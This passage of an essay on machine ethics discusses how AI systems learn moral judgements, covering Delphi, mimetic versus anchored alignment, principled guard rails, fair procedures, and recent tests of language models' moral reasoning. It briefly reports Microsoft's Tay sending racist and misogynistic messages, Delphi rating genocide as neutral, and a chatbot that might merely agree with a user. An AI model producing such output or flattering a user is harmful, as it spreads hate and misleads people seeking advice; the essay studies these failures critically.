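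They also object to averaging. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can come very close, and anyone can check it on a scale. Moral judgments can't be checked this way, and the majority may be prejudiced, as it is against Roma people in some parts of Europe. For the same reason, variety in the data helps a survey, which should record that people disagree about Policy A and Policy B, but causes trouble for a moral guide, which would be useless if it recommended both.

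Talat and colleagues' last concern is who is accountable for the model's verdict. A crowdworker can defend her opinion or change her mind in an argument, but once a model has combined her opinion with a million others, no particular person holds the resulting view. Talat and colleagues would prefer safety features that, like seat belts, don't require moral reasoning. That works for many machines, but a chatbot that people ask for advice about their families can hardly avoid moral questions.

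### Correcting the crowd

Jiang and colleagues accept that learning from a crowd isn't enough. In 1951, Rawls proposed looking for common patterns in many people's moral judgements. He later added that principles of justice should also correct those judgements. Jiang's team tried two corrections of this kind.

For Delphi+, the researchers selected about 78,000 questions that visitors had typed into the demonstration, many of them about race or gender, and asked at least three people to correct each answer. Disagreements on the human rights test fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. The new answers still came from a crowd, but the researchers chose the questions based on their own sense of justice.

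Delphi-Hybrid adds ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It breaks a situation into parts, collects verdicts on them from both Delphi and the rules, and looks for the overall verdict that produces the fewest contradictions. Delphi alone rates "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral, while the hybrid rates it as wrong. The hybrid did 3.7% better on morally loaded trick questions and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank. We should expect some loss on the Norm Bank because it consists of people's judgments, and rules meant to correct those judgments must sometimes disagree with them.

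### Mimetic and anchored alignment

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) name these approaches in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*. *Mimetic* alignment copies what people do, prefer or say about values, so a mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person. *Anchored* alignment ties a machine's behaviour to things that are valuable in themselves, such as honesty or fairness, so the machine would be honest even if most people weren't. They call anchored alignment *hybrid* if it also uses observations of people.

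Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse purely by imitating people on Twitter. Some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and it began to send similar ones. Microsoft shut it down within a day.

A robotic wheelchair did better with a similar method. It observed pedestrians keeping to the right and did the same. Kim and colleagues point out that on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle people. They call the wheelchair hybrid because its designers chose well-behaved pedestrians for it to learn from. The moral standard came from that choice, so the wheelchair itself could not tell good behaviour from bad.

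Their other examples come from the Moral Machine, a website that has collected over 30 million answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars. One research team used the answers to infer how much people value different potential victims, such as the young compared with the old. Kim and colleagues do not object to this as a description. In a later paper, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), Kim, Donaldson and Hooker consider what would happen if engineers built the results into cars. If a culture places less value on an ethnic minority, the cars would too. The website avoids this by leaving race out of its dilemmas, but then its results no longer describe the culture accurately, and nobody has checked whether the remaining preferences are ethical.

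Another team treated the answers as votes and designed a system to choose whatever the voters collectively ranked highest. In 2018, Kim and colleagues classed this as hybrid because it seemed to aim at maximising utility, which is a moral goal. In 2019 they were more doubtful, since "utility" here measures only what people prefer. With two options, this kind of vote picks the more popular one, which would be Policy B despite its smaller sum of happiness. Votes can also be unjust, as when a Pennsylvania convention voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny Black men the right to vote.

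### The shop theft test

Kim and colleagues want principles that don't depend on anyone's moral intuitions. They start from the idea that if a set of reasons justifies an act for one person, it justifies the same act for everyone who has those reasons. So a person must be able to rationally believe that her reasons would still apply if everyone acted on them.

They test this on someone who steals a watch from an open display in a shop. Call this person *a*:

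- C₁(a): *a* would like an item on display in a shop.
- C₂(a): *a* can get away with stealing it.
- A(a): *a* steals it.

The thief's plan is to steal whenever both reasons apply. In the 2019 version, the plan is ethical only if this is true:

◇ₐ P[∀x(C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A(a)]

∀x means "for every person x", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means that x treats the reasons on the left as justifying the act on the right. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". For the plan to pass the test, the thief must be able to rationally believe that everyone could steal for these reasons while he still wants the item, gets away with it and steals it. But if everyone did this, shops would install better security and he could no longer get away with it, so the plan fails.

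Researchers could check by observation whether the principle's condition holds, for example by asking shop owners what they would do if theft became common. People's moral opinions can also affect whether the condition holds. In some countries, drivers accept that others will join a main road without waiting for a gap, and they make room for them. Where drivers think this is wrong, nobody expects it, and it causes accidents. The designers of a self-driving car would need to account for the local opinion so that the car could predict what other drivers will do, but they wouldn't have to agree with it.

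The test seems to reject some innocent plans. Suppose a student goes to the library early on Sundays because she wants quiet and the library is quiet then. If everyone who wanted quiet did this, the library would be crowded. Her plan seems to fail for the same reason as the thief's, but she has done nothing wrong. Kim and colleagues require people to state their reasons as generally as they can, which stops the thief from making an exception for watches. This requirement doesn't help the student, whose reasons are already general.

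They add a principle of respect for other people's autonomy, and a principle of maximising expected utility among the acts that the other principles allow. They sum utility across people for simplicity, but concede in a footnote that the same starting point might instead support doing the best for whoever is worst off, or some combination of the two. Maximising the sum and helping the worst off favour different policies in the example of A and B, so if the other principles permit both policies, the choice depends on an assumption that the argument doesn't establish. Someone who rejects the crowd's opinion because people disagree about it has the same reason to question the principle of maximising expected utility.

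### Whether "machines ought to have our values" defeats itself

The designer of a mimetic system could avoid inferring "ought" from "is" by openly adopting the premise that machines ought to have our values. In 2018, Kim and colleagues called this premise "ultimately self-defeating" because people don't want to have all the values they observe in others. For example, most people cheat a little but don't want others to do the same.

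Whether this works depends on what "our values" means. Suppose 70% of customers keep the money when a cashier gives them too much change, but 80% say that people should return it. A machine that copies what customers do will keep the money, while one that copies what they say will return it. Both are mimetic in Kim and colleagues' sense, which covers survey answers as well as behaviour. Only the premise that machines should copy *behaviour* conflicts with what these customers want.

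We could revise the premise to say that machines ought to have the values people want them to have. This isn't self-defeating, because the machine now takes into account people's reluctance to see their faults copied. But the new premise could still lead to terrible results if people wanted machines to enforce slavery.

The 2019 paper makes this simpler objection. It now calls the premise unacceptable rather than self-defeating, because people have practised and condoned things such as slavery and racism. This is more convincing, but it is a moral objection, so it will persuade only someone who already has a standard by which those practices are wrong.

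### Where the standard could come from

Designers who want a standard beyond people's recorded reactions have several options.

| Source of the standard | Who chooses it | What people's reactions still contribute | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles that limit what the machine learns | Whoever writes the principles | Knowledge of facts and customs | People dispute the principles too |
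| Judgements of selected people | Whoever selects them | The selected people's judgements become the training data | We need a moral standard to select them |
| A fair procedure | Whoever designs it and decides who takes part | Votes, or reasons for accepting or rejecting a proposal | People disagree about which procedures are fair |
| Standards for social roles | The people with a stake in the role | Evidence of how well the machine performs the role | Some roles are unjust |

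Olson (2022) defends principles as "moral guard rails" in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*. He argues that a machine that learns all its morality from data has true moral beliefs only when it is lucky with the data. With guard rails, a chatbot could treat a hateful message as evidence of what its sender believes and still reject the message. The machine would continue to learn from people about conventions, such as what to wear to a meeting.

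Olson proposes a test based on research with children. Engineers train a system on correct judgements, then train it again on the same situations with the judgements reversed. The system should then change its answers about conventions, such as wearing shorts to a funeral, but not about hitting someone with a bat. A system without principles will copy the reversed judgements in both cases.

The test measures how firmly a system holds a principle, not whether the principle is right. Suppose the first round of training came from people who thought slavery acceptable, and the second from abolitionists. A system that went on accepting slavery would pass Olson's test. He admits that a critic could accuse the engineers who encode the principles of playing God, and he hopes that very abstract principles will depend less on one society's outlook. But an abstract rule against harm doesn't specify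 what counts as harm or whose harm counts.

Kim and colleagues object to using principles only as limits. If a machine learns moral norms from people within those limits, it still infers "ought" from "is", and if it learns only facts, it has no basis for deciding what to do with them. Engineers can solve this fairly easily for conventions by adding the principle that a machine ought to follow harmless local customs and letting it learn what the customs are. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) survey such methods in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* and recommend combining explicit principles with learning, but they leave aside who should choose the principles.

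A system could also learn from people with better judgement. Susan and Michael Anderson trained a program on the intuitions of professional ethicists, following W. D. Ross's view that the convictions of thoughtful, educated people are the data of ethics. Kim and colleagues raise the same difficulty that faced Kawall's appeal to moral exemplars. They add that if we had independent principles for picking reliable ethicists, we could give those principles to the machine directly. Ethicists also disagree with one another, and Kim and colleagues cite research in which ethicists' intuitions differed little from other people's.

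Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. He doubts that designers should be looking for the true moral principles. His approach has an advantage over the other options, because a spectator who loses a fair vote can accept the result as legitimate and still think it mistaken.

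But procedures that look fair can give different results. A majority vote among the spectators selects Policy B. Harsanyi's observer, who has an equal chance of being any of the six people, selects Policy A. Rawls asks what people would choose if they didn't even know their chances, and if they decide to protect the worst-off, they select Policy B. To choose between these procedures, we need a view about what fairness requires. We also have to decide who takes part, and the delegates in Pennsylvania may well have thought their vote was fair.

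Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise training machines on preferences. They would instead have a machine meet standards for its social role, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, and everyone with a stake in the role would negotiate those standards. The woman who asked a chatbot about her brother may prefer a reply that agrees with her, but a good adviser would ask about his side of the quarrel. Under the role's standards, the chatbot's makers would have a reason to train it to ask, even if she would rate that reply lower.

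A role can have clear standards and still be indefensible, as the role of plantation overseer was. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that enslaved people had a stake in that role and would never have agreed to its standards. This is a good answer, but it depends on who has to agree, not on what overseers normally do, so the proposal needs a fair procedure as much as Gabriel's does.

### Testing for more than agreement

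Whichever standard designers choose, they have to check whether the machine follows it. The usual test is how often its verdicts match people's. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nature* that matching verdicts isn't enough to establish moral competence, roughly the ability to reach acceptable answers for the right reasons. One difficulty, which they call the "facsimile problem", is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. According to UAB, a co-author's university, the researchers think evidence of competence would also be the best evidence that a model will keep behaving well when many people rely on it.

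People and language models can reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had both judge 500 short cases and, for some kinds of case, choose their reasons from a list. Three leading models from 2025 matched the majority verdict between 88.3% and 88.9% of the time, about as often as the human judges agreed with one another (88.1%).

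The researchers measured how much two judges' reasons overlapped by dividing the number of reasons they shared by the number of different reasons they gave between them. If one judge cites harm and dishonesty and another cites harm and disrespect, they share one reason out of three, for a score of 0.33. In everyday moral cases, pairs of people averaged 0.42, pairs of leading models 0.69, and pairs of one person and one model 0.35. So the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people. But people's reasons overlapped so little with each other's that 0.35 isn't a dramatic failure. Also, the reasons a model states may not be what produced its verdict.

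Other researchers assess the reasoning itself. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that most tests use short scenarios with the morally relevant features already highlighted. Their own tests check whether a model can pick out those features, weigh them, connect them to moral reasons, reach a coherent judgement and recognise when it needs more information. This last ability matters for the woman and her brother, because the chatbot has heard only her account.

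A larger test called MoReBench scores models' answers to moral dilemmas against checklists that philosophers wrote. Even the best models covered only about 60–75% of the checklists. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had to list every relevant consideration and the models only had to discuss the case. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write checklists too, the models' checklists covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points.

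This is good evidence that models know which considerations are relevant, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them. Four much smaller models did nearly as well on the checklists, at 81.2–86.2%, but scored below 60% when they had to discuss the same cases. A long list can include every important point without showing which should decide the matter. Zhu and Lazar accept that organising considerations into a sound answer is a separate ability.

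Philosophers' checklists are still a human standard. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) objects to relying on such a standard when people's values differ, and proposes looking at the structure of a model's judgements instead. Some faults can be found without a list of correct answers. For example, Zhu and Lazar mention a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

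A tester could also check whether a model's judgements follow from the reasons it gives. Suppose a model prefers Policy B and gives protecting the worst-off person as its reason. The tester then raises the sixth person's happiness under Policy A from −6 to +1, so that all six people are better off under A. If the model still prefers B, its stated reason doesn't explain its choice. If it switches to A, its judgements fit the reason in this case. But another model could give total happiness as its reason, choose A both times, and be just as consistent.
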